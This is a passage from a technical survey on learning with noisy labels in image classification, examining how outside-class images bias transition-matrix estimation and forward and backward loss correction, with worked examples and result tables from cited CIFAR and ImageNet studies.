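*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* derives the closed-set version of this error, where the row estimated from an impure anchor is a mixture of the rows of several known classes. Outside examples add T° to the mixture.

The same formula applies when the network cannot separate outside images from known ones. Take ten equally common classes with no closed-set noise, and let 40% of all images be outside images with evenly spread labels. If the outside images are also spread equally among the known classes they are confused with, v is 0.4. Each estimated row then has 0.64 on the diagonal and 0.04 everywhere else. The trainer would conclude that annotators mislabel 36% of cats, when they mislabel none.

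That is an extreme case. A well-trained network should separate at least the clearest cats from the zoo maps, and step 2 looks for those cats. Step 2 can select an outside image only if annotators label it "cat" more consistently than they label real cats "cat", which can happen with hard open-set noise. If annotators label 60% of cats and 90% of leopards "cat", the search picks a leopard, and the estimated diagonal entry is 0.9 instead of 0.6. This contaminated anchor makes the estimated flip rate for cats too low, so the correction for cats is too weak.

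A practical detail of the method can have the opposite effect. Patrini and colleagues found that the image at the 97th percentile of the scores for label i usually worked better than the highest-scoring image. If the ranking covers the whole dataset, that image lies at the edge of the top 3%. With 25 equally common classes, each holds 4% of a clean dataset, but only 2.4% once outside images make up 40%. The image at the 97th percentile for "cat" is then no longer a cat. The evenly labelled outside images rank just below the cats, because they are at least sometimes labelled "cat", and so the estimated row is T° itself. If this happens to every class, all the rows are identical and T has no inverse. The percentile rule also failed on CIFAR-100, which has no outside images. Patrini and colleagues suspected that it had too few images per class, but another reason may be that each class makes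 up only 1% of the data.

The estimator seems to produce few harmful spurious flips when the data contains no outside images. Patrini and colleagues tested it on datasets to which they had added no noise, so the correct T was close to the identity. On CIFAR-10 with the 32-layer network, forward correction with the estimated matrix scored 90.5%, against 90.1% for plain cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 68.1% and 68.5%, respectively. Each score came from a single run. Xia and colleagues trained on data with outside images, but they report estimation errors only for their own extended matrix, so we can't tell from their results how large the standard estimator's spurious flip rates were.

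More data may not make the anchor method much more accurate. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that the method inherits the network's error at a single image, and in their closed-set tests its error levelled off as the dataset grew. Their alternative uses a group of images instead. For each label, they train a classifier to separate that label from all the others, select a high-scoring group in held-out data where the label is most common, and count the recorded labels in the group.

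Judging by its definition, this count should remove one source of spurious flips. If the classifier ranks cats first and annotators label every cat correctly, the count gives 100% "cat", even if the classifier has low confidence. But the count doesn't keep consistently labelled leopards out of the group, and the matrix still has no row for outside examples.

### Using a small trusted set

*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) avoids the search for anchors by assuming that the trainer has a few images with verified labels. Its method, gold loss correction, also starts by training a network on the noisy labels. It then averages the network's outputs over all trusted images of class i to get row i. The final network trains with forward correction on the noisy images and without correction on the trusted ones.

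This helped greatly on closed-set noise. With 5% trusted data on CIFAR-10 and labels flipped from one class to another, test error averaged 6.6% across all noise strengths, compared with 38.6% for forward correction with estimated anchors and 53.3% without correction. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, replacing the estimate with the true matrix improved the result by only about one percentage point.

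A trusted image labeled "cat" cannot actually show a leopard, so contaminated anchors are no longer a problem. Hedging is still a problem, and it may matter more because the average covers ordinary and difficult cats as well as the clearest one. The mixture formula applies again, but v is now the average probability of "outside" that the network implicitly mixes into its output for trusted cats. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their networks were overconfident, which would make this error smaller. But they assumed that all images came from the known classes, so their tests don't measure the error.

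If the trusted images also have their original recorded labels, it is safer to count the flips directly, as Patrini and colleagues did on Clothing1M. If annotators never confuse known classes, every verified cat has the recorded label "cat" and the count gives the identity matrix. But the people checking the images must be able to answer "none of these". If they have to choose a known class for a zoo map recorded as "cat" and choose "jasmine", the count includes a false flip from jasmine to cat.

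Hendrycks and colleagues also tried counting the network's top predictions on trusted images instead of averaging its probabilities. Under closed-set noise this gave a badly biased matrix, because a network that assigns "cat" 60% probability predicts "cat" every time. With only open-set noise, the same bias would be useful, because a network that assigns cat images 64% probability for "cat" and 4% for every other class would yield the identity matrix, which is correct.

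Methods that replace verified labels with a model's predictions carry a different risk, because the model has to assign every outside image to a known class. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), for example, trains this model on a subset of the data that it treats as clean. Suppose the model classifies every known image correctly and spreads the outside images, which make up 40% of the data, evenly over the ten classes. Among the images it assigns to "cat", 60% are cats labelled "cat" and 40% are outside images, a tenth of which are labelled "cat". If the trainer computes flip rates from all of these images, the diagonal is again 0.64.

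*Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (Kye, Choi and colleagues, 2021) also uses verified images but recomputes T for every batch, because its method relabels noisy images during training. The paper proves a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with more verified images per class and a larger noisy dataset. However, more data of either kind doesn't supply the missing row, and relabelling can only move an outside image from one known class to another.

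### Comparing the labels of neighbours

Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, use neither anchors nor trusted labels. They assume that each image and its two nearest neighbours, measured in the network's features, have the same true class. How often neighbours' recorded labels agree then reveals T. If πᵢ is the share of class i and labels are independent given the class, two neighbours have labels j and k with probability

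Σᵢ πᵢTᵢⱼTᵢₖ.

The method counts how often each single label, pair and triple occurs, then searches for the matrix T and the class shares that best reproduce these counts. Zhu and colleagues prove that the solution is unique provided that the neighbour assumption holds, that T is invertible, and that the correct label is the most likely one for every class.

The assumption holds only approximately. On CIFAR-10, 99.99% of triples shared a true class when the features came from clean labels, and 78% did when the features came from labels with 40% noise. On CIFAR-100, 65% did at the same noise level. Even so, the estimates were closer to the true T than those of the revision method described below.

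Outside images can satisfy the neighbour assumption and still distort the result. If zoo maps are neighbours of other zoo maps, they form an extra class whose labels follow T°, and T has no row for it. With 40% evenly labelled outside images and no closed-set noise, two neighbours have the same label with probability

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64.

A symmetric ten-class T with 0.80 on the diagonal and 0.023 elsewhere reproduces the pair counts, so the estimated flip rate is 20% when the true rate is zero. But this matrix predicts that all three labels in a triple agree with probability 0.51, when the actual probability is 0.604. The estimate would have to be a compromise between fitting the pairs and fitting the triples. A large mismatch could therefore indicate outside images, although neighbours from different known classes would also cause one.

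Hard open-set noise is more difficult to detect. If annotators label every leopard "cat", the leopards' labels always match their neighbours' labels, and the method counts the leopards as correctly labelled cats. This creates no spurious flips, but it also means the method can't reveal that the data contains leopards.

### Revising T during training

*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* proposes T-Revision, which treats the anchor estimate as a first guess and adds a matrix ΔT that is trained together with the classifier. Each example's loss is weighted by the model's probability that the recorded label is the true class, divided by its probability that this label would be recorded. Training stops when the error in predicting recorded labels is lowest on a noisy validation set. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, revision raised the accuracy of forward correction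 from 77.9% to 81.1%.

Fine-tuning the flip rates is unlikely to remove large spurious ones. The validation set also contains outside images, and the stopping rule uses only the most likely recorded label. For a clear image of a cat, that label is "cat" whether the diagonal entry is 0.6 or 1, so correcting the entry would not change the result. The steps are also very small. With the Adam optimiser, each step changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate, here 0.0000005. Even 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 would move an entry by only about 0.035, much less than the 0.4 needed to raise it from 0.6 to 1.

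The experiments also did not force the revised matrix to remain a valid table of probabilities. A course project by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?*, notes that negative entries can make the weighted loss negative and training unstable.

### Correcting for flips that never happened

In the earlier ten-class dataset, 40% of the images are outside images with labels spread evenly across the classes, and there is no closed-set noise. The correct T is the identity matrix. Multiplying the losses by its inverse or the predictions by its transpose changes nothing, so even a perfect estimate of T makes both corrections equivalent to plain cross-entropy.

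Suppose the trainer uses the ten-class matrix with 0.6 on the diagonal. The anchor estimate came close to this matrix in the extreme case above. A trainer could also arrive at it by checking a sample, finding that 40% of the labels are wrong, and assuming symmetric noise. The table shows which prediction minimises the average of each loss over the recorded labels.

| Image | Plain cross-entropy | Backward correction | Forward correction |
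|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat, always labelled "cat" | 100% cat | no minimum | 100% cat |
| Blurred image, 70% cat and 30% dog | 70% cat, 30% dog | no minimum | 73% cat, 27% dog |
| Outside image, labels spread evenly | 10% each class | 10% each class | 10% each class |

Most images in this dataset are correctly labelled. As in the earlier ten-class example, the backward-corrected loss on these images has no lower limit, because no flipped labels offset the nine weights of −0.08.

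The outside images might seem to prevent this, since their even labels penalise confidence. They are not enough. Let s be the gap between the score of the top class and the scores of the others. When s is large, the loss on a correctly labelled image is about −0.72s, and the average loss on an equally confident outside prediction is about 0.9s. Over the whole dataset this gives

0.6 × (−0.72s) + 0.4 × 0.9s = −0.07s.

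The network can therefore lower its total loss without limit by becoming more certain about every image, including the zoo maps. Under plain cross-entropy, the total loss would be about +0.36s, and the outside images would limit the network's confidence.

Forward correction does much less damage. The loss on a clear cat can't fall below 0.51, but it reaches that minimum when the network correctly predicts 100% cat. The correction makes the prediction for the blurred image slightly too confident but doesn't change the order of the classes. It also damps implausible labels, which may slow learning on difficult images. These results follow from the definitions of the losses and don't measure how much test accuracy a real network would lose.

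Forward correction keeps the right top class here because the spurious flips are symmetric. Suppose instead that annotators never confuse jasmine and cats, but the estimated rate of cats being labeled "jasmine" is 40%. An image that is 60% likely to show jasmine and 40% likely to show a cat gets those labels in the same proportions. Under that estimate, only 60% of cats are labeled "cat", so the correction raises the target for "cat" to 0.4/0.6, or 67%. The classifier then learns to predict "cat" for an image that more likely shows jasmine, even though the image belongs to a known class.

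## What corrected training scores on data with outside examples

The calculations so far predict what each loss rewards, but not how accurate a trained network will be. Only a handful of experiments, all from 2018 to 2021, measure accuracy directly, and most use CIFAR-10 with outside images that the researchers inserted. The one study that includes backward correction found that it lowered accuracy in every CIFAR-10 test with outside images. The effect of forward correction on accuracy ranges from a gain of almost 11 points to a drop of about 3.

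### The first direct test

Wang and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with images from outside its ten classes, and each new image kept the label of the one it replaced. This is easy open-set noise because the labels are spread evenly across the ten classes.

They tried six kinds of outside image. Three came from other datasets: CIFAR-100, the SVHN house numbers, and ImageNet32, which contains shrunken photographs from the ImageNet collection. They left out any image from a CIFAR-10 class. The other three kinds were CIFAR-10 images badly damaged by adding heavy random (Gaussian) noise, setting 75% of the picture to black or white, or reducing the resolution to 4 by 4 pixels. For comparison, they also trained on 40% symmetric closed-set noise. Both corrections used a matrix estimated from the noisy data. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the clean test images.

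| Wrong labels (40% of the data) | Plain cross-entropy | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set noise | 62.38 | 75.18 | 77.81 |
| SVHN house numbers | 56.44 | 52.03 | 56.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.92 | 55.97 | 64.18 |
| ImageNet32 | 58.63 | 52.35 | 66.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 61.96 | 54.98 | 72.70 |
| Blacked or whited out | 57.40 | 50.24 | 63.80 |
| Low resolution | 56.93 | 49.58 | 62.65 |

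The same network reached 84.85% on clean data. On closed-set noise, backward correction recovered 57% of the lost accuracy and forward correction recovered 69%. With outside images, backward correction scored 4 to 7 points below plain cross-entropy in every case. Forward correction did not improve on cross-entropy when the outside images were house numbers and improved on it very little when they came from CIFAR-100, but it gained 8 points with ImageNet32 images and almost 11 with Gaussian noise.

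In the rows for images from other datasets, every remaining CIFAR-10 image has its correct label, so the correct T is the identity matrix. With that matrix, the three columns would agree, apart from random variation between runs. The gaps between them must therefore come from spurious flip rates in the estimated matrix. The harm to backward correction fits the earlier calculation for such flip rates, but why a wrong matrix sometimes helped forward correction still needs explaining.

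### Larger images and web searches

Wang and colleagues also ran two larger tests. In the first, they picked 200 ImageNet classes at random and mixed in images from the other 800, until outside images made up 20% of each class. In the second, they trained on about 1.2 million images from Google searches, with an unknown amount and mix of noise. They had no clean test set for the search images, so they froze the trained network, fitted a new last layer on clean CIFAR-100 images and measured accuracy on the CIFAR-100 test set.

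| Training data | Network | Plain cross-entropy | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 20% outside images | ResNet-50 | 58.51 | 59.32 | 64.17 |
| ImageNet, 20% outside images | Inception-v3 | 60.73 | 61.27 | 65.48 |
| Web search | ResNet-50 | 57.32 | 58.75 | 61.65 |
| Web search | Inception-v3 | 53.82 | 54.02 | 58.28 |

Forward correction gained 4 to 6 points in all four comparisons, and backward correction scored slightly higher than plain cross-entropy. The web-search gains are hard to interpret because search results also contain closed-set noise, which forward correction is designed to handle, and because the test measured the quality of the network's features rather than the classifier trained with the corrected loss.

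The ImageNet result is a more serious exception, because all the inserted noise was open-set. Backward correction did no harm here, possibly because its weights were milder. For 200 classes and 20% symmetric noise, the inverse of T gives the recorded label a weight of 1.25, compared with 1.72 in the ten-class example with 40% noise. The milder weights don't explain forward correction's gain of about 5 points.

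### Stronger training recipes

Wang and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 tests with a small seven-layer network and without the usual data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping training images). A network trained this way easily memorises wrong labels, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

Results on closed-set noise show how much the training setup matters. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) tested forward correction with a 34-layer network, crop and flip augmentation, and a validation set to choose the best epoch. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, plain cross-entropy scored 81.9% and forward correction with an estimated matrix scored 83.3%. That is a gain of 1.4 points, compared with the 15.4 points Wang and colleagues found at the same noise level.

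When the training data contains outside images, a better training recipe can turn forward correction's small gain over plain cross-entropy into a loss. Wei and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with CIFAR-100 images and trained a 40-layer network for 200 epochs. Over five runs, plain cross-entropy averaged 88.5% and forward correction 85.5%. Their method, which adds more outside images with changing random labels, raised cross-entropy to 91.5% and forward correction to 88.9%, leaving forward correction still about 2.5 points behind.

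Outside images may not cause the whole deficit. In the same experiments, forward correction also trailed by 2.0 points at 20% symmetric closed-set noise, though it led by 2.6 points at 50% and by 6.1 points on asymmetric noise. Using an estimated matrix seems to lower accuracy in itself, and the effect is visible when there is little closed-set noise to correct.

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) report further scores in *Instance Correction for Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*. They used the same type of seven-layer network as Wang and colleagues, but with a different optimiser, twice as many epochs and a validation set. They didn't report scores for plain cross-entropy, so we can't tell from their results whether correction helped. The next table compares the four studies on CIFAR-100 images, using each study's setting closest to 40% outside images.

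| Study | Network | Noise | Plain cross-entropy | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | 7 layers | 40% outside | 62.92 | 64.18 |
| Xia and colleagues, 2020 | 18 layers | 30% outside, 10% closed-set | 86.35 | 86.23 |
| Wei and colleagues, 2021 | 40 layers | 40% outside | 88.45 | 85.54 |
| Xia and colleagues, 2021 | 7 layers | 40% outside | not reported | 72.07 |

The effect of correction can be measured only against plain cross-entropy under the same recipe, so scores from different rows should not be compared. With 40% house numbers, forward correction scored 71.4% in the 2021 tests and 56.7% in the 2018 tests, on nearly the same network. That difference of almost 15 points is larger than any gain or loss from correction on outside images.

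Even without such a baseline, the 2021 scores show how forward correction's accuracy changes as the share of outside images grows. When those images were house numbers, its accuracy fell from 74.3% at a 20% share to 36.3% at 80%. The accuracy of MentorNet, a method that trains only on the examples with the smallest loss, fell from 82.8% to 64.9%. On 50 classes of real web images from WebVision, the gap was much smaller, with forward correction scoring 56.4% and MentorNet 57.7%.

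### Changing the share of outside images

The most detailed comparison is in *Extended T*, where Xia and colleagues mixed closed-set and open-set noise in CIFAR-10. They varied total noise from 20% to 80%, and the open-set share of that noise from 25% to 75%. For each setting, they trained an 18-layer network five times, with crops and flips. The table shows forward correction's accuracy minus that of plain cross-entropy, in percentage points, at 80% total noise.

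| Closed-set noise / outside images | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% | +3.0 | +4.5 | +0.1 |
| 40% / 40% | +1.9 | +1.8 | −2.9 |
| 20% / 60% | −3.1 | −0.4 | −2.2 |

In every column, forward correction does worse in the last row than in the first. The drop is far too large to be chance for SVHN, and probably too large for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet32 it could easily be chance, since forward correction's standard deviation there was between 3.1 and 4.5 points.

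The table alone can't show that outside images caused the drop, because closed-set noise shrinks as their share grows. With SVHN, plain cross-entropy improved from 75.1% to 81.7% between the first row and the last, while forward correction rose only from 78.1% to 78.7%. Plain cross-entropy may have caught up simply because there were fewer flipped labels to correct.

The other noise levels help to separate the two causes, because some pairs of settings have the same amount of closed-set noise. For example, closed-set noise makes up 15% of the data both when total noise is 20% and a quarter of it is open-set, and when total noise is 60% and three quarters of it is open-set. Outside images make up 5% of the data in the first setting and 45% in the second.

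| Outside images from | Forward minus plain, 5% outside | Forward minus plain, 45% outside |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| ImageNet32 | −0.8 | −2.3 |

Forward correction's relative performance falls from the first setting to the second with all three kinds of outside image. It should have helped more in the second, where 27% of the known-class images have flipped labels, compared with 16% in the first. A second pair of settings, with 20% closed-set noise and outside images rising from 20% to 60%, shows a similar drop for SVHN and ImageNet32, but for CIFAR-100 the deficit shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.4.

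When three-quarters of the noise was open-set, forward correction scored 0.1 to 3.1 points below plain cross-entropy at all four noise levels and with all three kinds of image. The smallest differences mean little individually, but forward correction would be unlikely to score lower in all twelve comparisons by chance.

T-Revision, which adjusts the estimated matrix during training, did better than forward correction even though its matrix also lacks an outside row. At 80% total noise, it beat plain cross-entropy with every kind of image and every open-set share. As the open-set share rose from 25% to 75%, its lead also shrank, from 6.0 to 1.3 points with SVHN, from 6.9 to 3.9 with CIFAR-100, and from 5.2 to 0.3 with ImageNet32.

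### Why forward correction sometimes gains

Wang and colleagues attribute forward correction's gains to outside images that look enough like CIFAR-10 classes to act as closed-set noise. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet32 have many narrow classes and include some of these images. For example, a bus labelled "cat" is much like a mislabelled truck. A house number resembles nothing in CIFAR-10, so correction has no suitable class to move it to. Wang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the 200-class ImageNet test, where the outside classes also include close relatives of the known ones.

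The explanation fits the ImageNet32 and SVHN results, but CIFAR-100 also contains look-alikes such as buses and wolves, and forward correction gained only 1.3 points there. More importantly, if buses acted like mislabelled trucks, backward correction should have gained too, as it did on closed-set noise, but it lost 7.0 points with CIFAR-100 images and 6.3 with ImageNet32.

Another possible explanation, which applies only to forward correction, is that it damps implausible labels. When the estimated matrix is symmetric, this damping is all that forward correction does. Outside images with evenly spread labels should produce a roughly symmetric estimate, so most of the gains probably come from damping.

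An outside image's resemblance to a known class may still matter, because it affects the probability the network gives the image's label. If the network gives a bus a probability of 0.9 of being a truck, it gives the label "cat" about 0.01, so the damping is strong. If it gives a house number about 0.1 for every class, the damping is much weaker. Forward correction would then protect the network better from buses than from house numbers, and backward correction would not protect it from either.

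If damping is what helps, losses that damp without a matrix should also help. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss* tests several such losses in Wang and colleagues' set-up, and takes its figures for plain cross-entropy and forward correction from their paper. The Lq loss multiplies each example's gradient by the probability of the recorded label raised to the power 0.7. Mean absolute error multiplies it by the probability itself. A truncated version of the Lq loss drops any example whose recorded label has a probability below 0.5. The influence given for forward correction assumes the matrix for 40% symmetric noise.

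| Loss | Influence of a label with probability 0.01 | Accuracy, 40% CIFAR-100 images | Accuracy, 40% closed-set noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 1 | 62.92 | 62.38 |
| Forward correction | 0.11 | 64.18 | 77.81 |
| Lq | 0.04 | 71.10 | 64.79 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.01 | 75.06 | 74.31 |
| Truncated Lq | 0 | 79.55 | 79.12 |

With outside images, accuracy rises steadily as the damping gets stronger. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (2019) reports results consistent with this trend for three methods that train only on examples with small losses, which is the most extreme form of damping. Using the same type of network and 40% outside images, these methods scored between 79.3% and 80.6% with CIFAR-100, ImageNet32 and SVHN images.

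The order doesn't hold for closed-set noise, where forward correction did much better than the Lq loss despite damping less. So how much a loss damps very implausible labels can't be the only thing that matters. The losses also treat labels of moderate probability differently, and the figures come from two research groups. Still, damping explains more of the open-set results than resemblance alone. A trainer who sees a gain from forward correction on outside images might therefore get a larger one from a loss that needs no matrix.

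Damping does not obviously explain the largest gain, which came on images with Gaussian noise. A network should be as undecided about these as about house numbers, so forward correction should have helped equally little. Enough of the original picture may survive for the network to recognise it. Unlike house numbers, the damaged images show known classes, so a barely visible truck labelled "cat" is closed-set noise. Wang and colleagues also don't specify whether a damaged image keeps its original label. If it does, the label is correct but the image is hard to recognise.

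The contrast may also be unreliable. In 2018, Wang and colleagues reported forward-correction scores of 72.7% with Gaussian noise and 56.7% with house numbers, but did not report the variation between runs. In 2021, Xia and colleagues ran each test five times and found scores of 71.5% with Gaussian noise and 71.4% with house numbers. Their scores were also similar with CIFAR-100 images (72.1%) and ImageNet32 images (70.7%). The low 2018 score on house numbers may therefore be the unusual result, and it is one of the main pieces of evidence for the resemblance explanation.

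### Modern and pretrained networks

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested either correction on open-set noise, whether with pretrained networks or with networks trained from scratch. In the closest recent work, Feng and colleagues ran controlled tests on a frozen pretrained network, but only with closed-set noise. Adding outside images to that setup could not damage the network's features, because training doesn't change them, but the last layer would still learn from the biased targets.

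Modern training may also leave fewer errors for loss correction to fix. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), which studies how to remove the effect of wrong labels from a trained network, inserted CIFAR-100 images with arbitrary labels into CIFAR-10. Plain training reached 95.1% accuracy with both 30% and 60% noise, close to the accuracy on clean data. The paper reports no loss-correction results for these tests. At that accuracy, even a perfect method could gain only a few points, while a drop like the one Wei and colleagues measured would increase the number of errors by more than half.

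### Signs of failure in practice

Two warning signs are that forward correction scores no better than plain cross-entropy and that backward correction scores worse. To check for them, a trainer can train all three versions with the same network, augmentation and number of epochs, then compare them on images with verified labels. Recorded labels are a poor substitute because they bias the comparison toward plain cross-entropy.

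On closed-set noise, Wang and colleagues found that backward correction gained 2.1 points and forward correction 5.1 at 20% noise, and that both gained more than 12 points at 40%. If neither method helps on a dataset with a similar share of wrong labels, flips between known classes are probably not the main problem, or the estimate of T is poor.

A score below plain cross-entropy doesn't prove that the data contain outside images. At 20% symmetric closed-set noise, backward correction scored below plain cross-entropy in the tests of Patrini and colleagues, and forward correction did so in those of Wei and colleagues. A gain doesn't rule out outside images either, since both corrections beat plain cross-entropy in the 200-class ImageNet test. At heavy noise, the trainer also needs several runs of each version because scores can vary widely between runs. At 80% noise in *Extended T*, forward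 correction's standard deviation between runs was 1.7 to 4.5 points, about as large as most of the differences between corrected and plain training.

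## How much harm outside examples do without any correction

A correction can recover at most the accuracy that outside images take away under plain cross-entropy. Researchers disagree about how much that is. *Partial-label Learning with Mixed Closed-set and Open-set Out-of-candidate Examples* (2023) criticizes earlier methods for a "prejudice" against outside examples, which they try to filter out, and credits Wei and colleagues with prompting a rethink. In contrast, *Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space* reports that outside images from classes similar to the known ones significantly lowered the accuracy of an existing method. Part of the disagreement comes from experiments that change several things at once.

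### Adding outside images to a training set

In an early test, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a six-layer network on a fixed set of correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus growing numbers of randomly labelled images. Adding CIFAR-100 images lowered accuracy only about half as much as adding more CIFAR-10 images, and adding white-noise images did not lower it at all.

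Wei and colleagues tested whether outside images could help. They trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain cross-entropy. Each training step used 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 images from a second pool. The pool held either outside images, taken from a collection of 300,000 photographs with the CIFAR classes removed, or artificial images of the ten known classes. Each pool image kept the same random label throughout training.

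Adding a small pool of outside images to CIFAR-10 with clean labels lowered accuracy, but the harm faded as the pool grew. When the CIFAR-10 labels had 40% symmetric closed-set noise, adding a large pool of outside images raised accuracy above training without them. Adding randomly labelled images of the known classes lowered accuracy in both cases.

Pool size changed how often each wrong label came back, and therefore how easily the network could memorise it. Over 200 epochs the network drew about 10 million pool images, so it saw each image about 1,000 times in a pool of 10,000 but only 33 times in a pool of 300,000. Half of every batch came from the pool whatever its size, so the amount of noise per step stayed the same. The result therefore does not show that more open-set noise does less harm. Training on a fixed web dataset is closer to using the small pool, because the same outside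 images return with the same labels in every epoch.

### The capacity argument

Wei and colleagues explain the benefit with the capacity argument mentioned earlier, that memorising the outside images leaves the network less room to memorise the wrong labels in CIFAR-10. As evidence, they show that late in training the loss on those wrong labels was higher when the pool was larger, so the network had fitted them more slowly.

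The idea comes from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017), which found that networks needed more epochs to fit a larger dataset, especially when it contained noise. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the number of epochs needed to memorise a dataset depended mainly on the fraction of the model's capacity that the dataset filled.

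*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) provides new evidence that points the other way. Attri and Guth trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. According to the curve they fitted, a network needs to see each image about 59 times to memorise 95% of 3,125 labels, but only about 36 times for 50,000 labels. Unrelated examples seem to make each label easier to memorise. However, they ran each setting only once, and the effect weakened or vanished when they replaced the photographs with random pixels and increased the batch size with the dataset. They also found that larger datasets need wider networks, so capacity eventually runs out.

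Wei and colleagues measured the slower fitting, but the explanation based on capacity is less certain. Learning to be unsure about outside images does not explain the gain either. When they trained the network directly to assign equal probability to every class on those images, accuracy under 40% closed-set noise was 78.1%, compared with 77.9% without the images.

*Open-Sampling* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2022) proves that adding outside images with evenly random labels leaves the best possible classifier's answers unchanged. Such images add the same amount to the probability of every label at a given input, so the most likely label stays the most likely. This reasoning doesn't require the added images to be outside ones, so it applies equally to randomly labelled cats and dogs, which did lower accuracy in the 2021 experiment. The difference between the two kinds of image must therefore come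 from finite data and from how networks learn.

The theorem also depends on the outside images' labels being spread evenly across the classes. In a second experiment, Wei, Tao and colleagues gave all the outside images the label of one rare class, and accuracy fell.

### Replacing images and adding them

In most noisy datasets, outside images take places that correctly labelled images could have filled. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. A comparison with a fully clean dataset therefore overstates the harm from the outside images themselves, because it includes the harm from the missing correct images, which removing the outside images would not restore.

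Even so, outside images can do much less harm than flipped labels. The table shows the accuracy Wei and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with plain cross-entropy. They used the same type of 40-layer network in every test.

| Wrong labels | Correctly labelled images left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% closed-set | 40,000 | 86.9 |
| 40% closed-set | 30,000 | 77.6 |
| 50% closed-set | 25,000 | 69.5 |
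| 40% outside images (CIFAR-100) | 30,000 | 88.5 |

At 40% noise, accuracy was 11 points higher with outside images than with flipped labels. Outside images at 40% also did less harm than flipped labels at 20%, although they left fewer correctly labeled images.

The older tests by Wang and colleagues don't show this advantage. At 40% noise, their small network scored about the same with outside images as with flipped labels, or lower. Outside images therefore aren't always less harmful than flipped labels, though they were in the other experiments here.

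Another set of results seems to show that outside images do considerable harm. CIFAR100N is CIFAR-100 with some labels flipped. CIFAR80N treats 20 of the 100 classes as outside and flips labels among the other 80. *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* reports results for plain training on both. The figures in brackets give the total noise in CIFAR80N, which is 0.2 + 0.8 times the flip rate, a formula from *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025).

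| Flipped labels among known classes | CIFAR100N, accuracy (total noise) | CIFAR80N, accuracy (total noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 35.1 (20%) | 29.4 (36%) |
| 40% asymmetric | 27.3 (40%) | 22.3 (52%) |
| 80% symmetric | 4.4 (80%) | 4.2 (84%) |

At a 20% flip rate, both datasets have 400 correctly labelled training images per known class. CIFAR80N should be slightly easier because it has fewer classes to tell apart, yet plain training scored almost 6 points lower on it. The obvious cause is its 10,000 outside images. The scores are averages over the last ten epochs, when the network has had the most time to memorise, so the gap fits the harm that Wei and colleagues saw from small pools. The columns have different amounts of noise, though, so they can't show whether an outside image does more harm than a flipped label.

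### A theory for equal amounts of noise

Feng and colleagues, in *Unveiling Open-set Noise*, compare open-set and closed-set noise mathematically. For each input, they define an open-set ratio O, the probability that the true class is outside the class set, and a closed-set ratio C, the probability that the true class is in the set but the annotator records a different one. They then consider two equally common inputs with the same total, O + C, where the first has more open-set noise and the second has more closed-set noise.

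The error at an input is the probability that the input belongs to a known class other than the one the classifier predicts. The harm from noise is how far this error rises above its lowest possible value.

The classifier's response depends on how far it has memorised its labels, so Feng and colleagues consider two extremes. In the fitted case, the network's output equals the noisy posterior. In the overfitted case, it puts all its probability on the label recorded for each training example. They approximate the fitted case by training only a final linear layer on a frozen pretrained network, and the overfitted case by training a whole network from scratch.

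By their first theorem, open-set noise raises the error less than closed-set noise in both the fitted and overfitted cases. Their second theorem covers easy and hard open-set noise without closed-set noise. Easy noise then does at most as much harm as hard noise in the fitted case, and at least as much in the overfitted case.

An ambiguous image shows why the order changes. Suppose there are ten known classes, and the image shows a dog with probability 0.3, a cat with probability 0.2 and a leopard, which is an outside class, with probability 0.5. The best answer among the known classes is "dog". Easy noise spreads the leopard's 0.5 evenly, adding 0.05 to each label, so "dog" stays ahead of "cat". Hard noise adds all 0.5 to "cat", which puts it ahead of "dog" by 0.7 to 0.3.

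| Open-set noise | Fitted prediction | Rise in error, fitted | Average rise in error, overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | dog (0.35) | 0 | 0.145 |
| Hard | cat (0.70) | 0.10 | 0.07 |

A fitted network averages over the labels. Easy noise raises all ten classes equally, so it can't change which one the network predicts, while hard noise can push "cat" past "dog". An overfitted network repeats whichever label the annotator wrote. Under easy noise this is often "truck" or "ship", which is certain to be wrong, while under hard noise it is "cat", which might be right. Hard noise therefore does less harm than easy noise to an overfitted network, provided the class that receives the hard labels is more probable than the average known class at that input. This is usually true when the input resembles that class, since a picture that might be a leopard is more likely to be a cat than a ship.

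### How much the theory assumes

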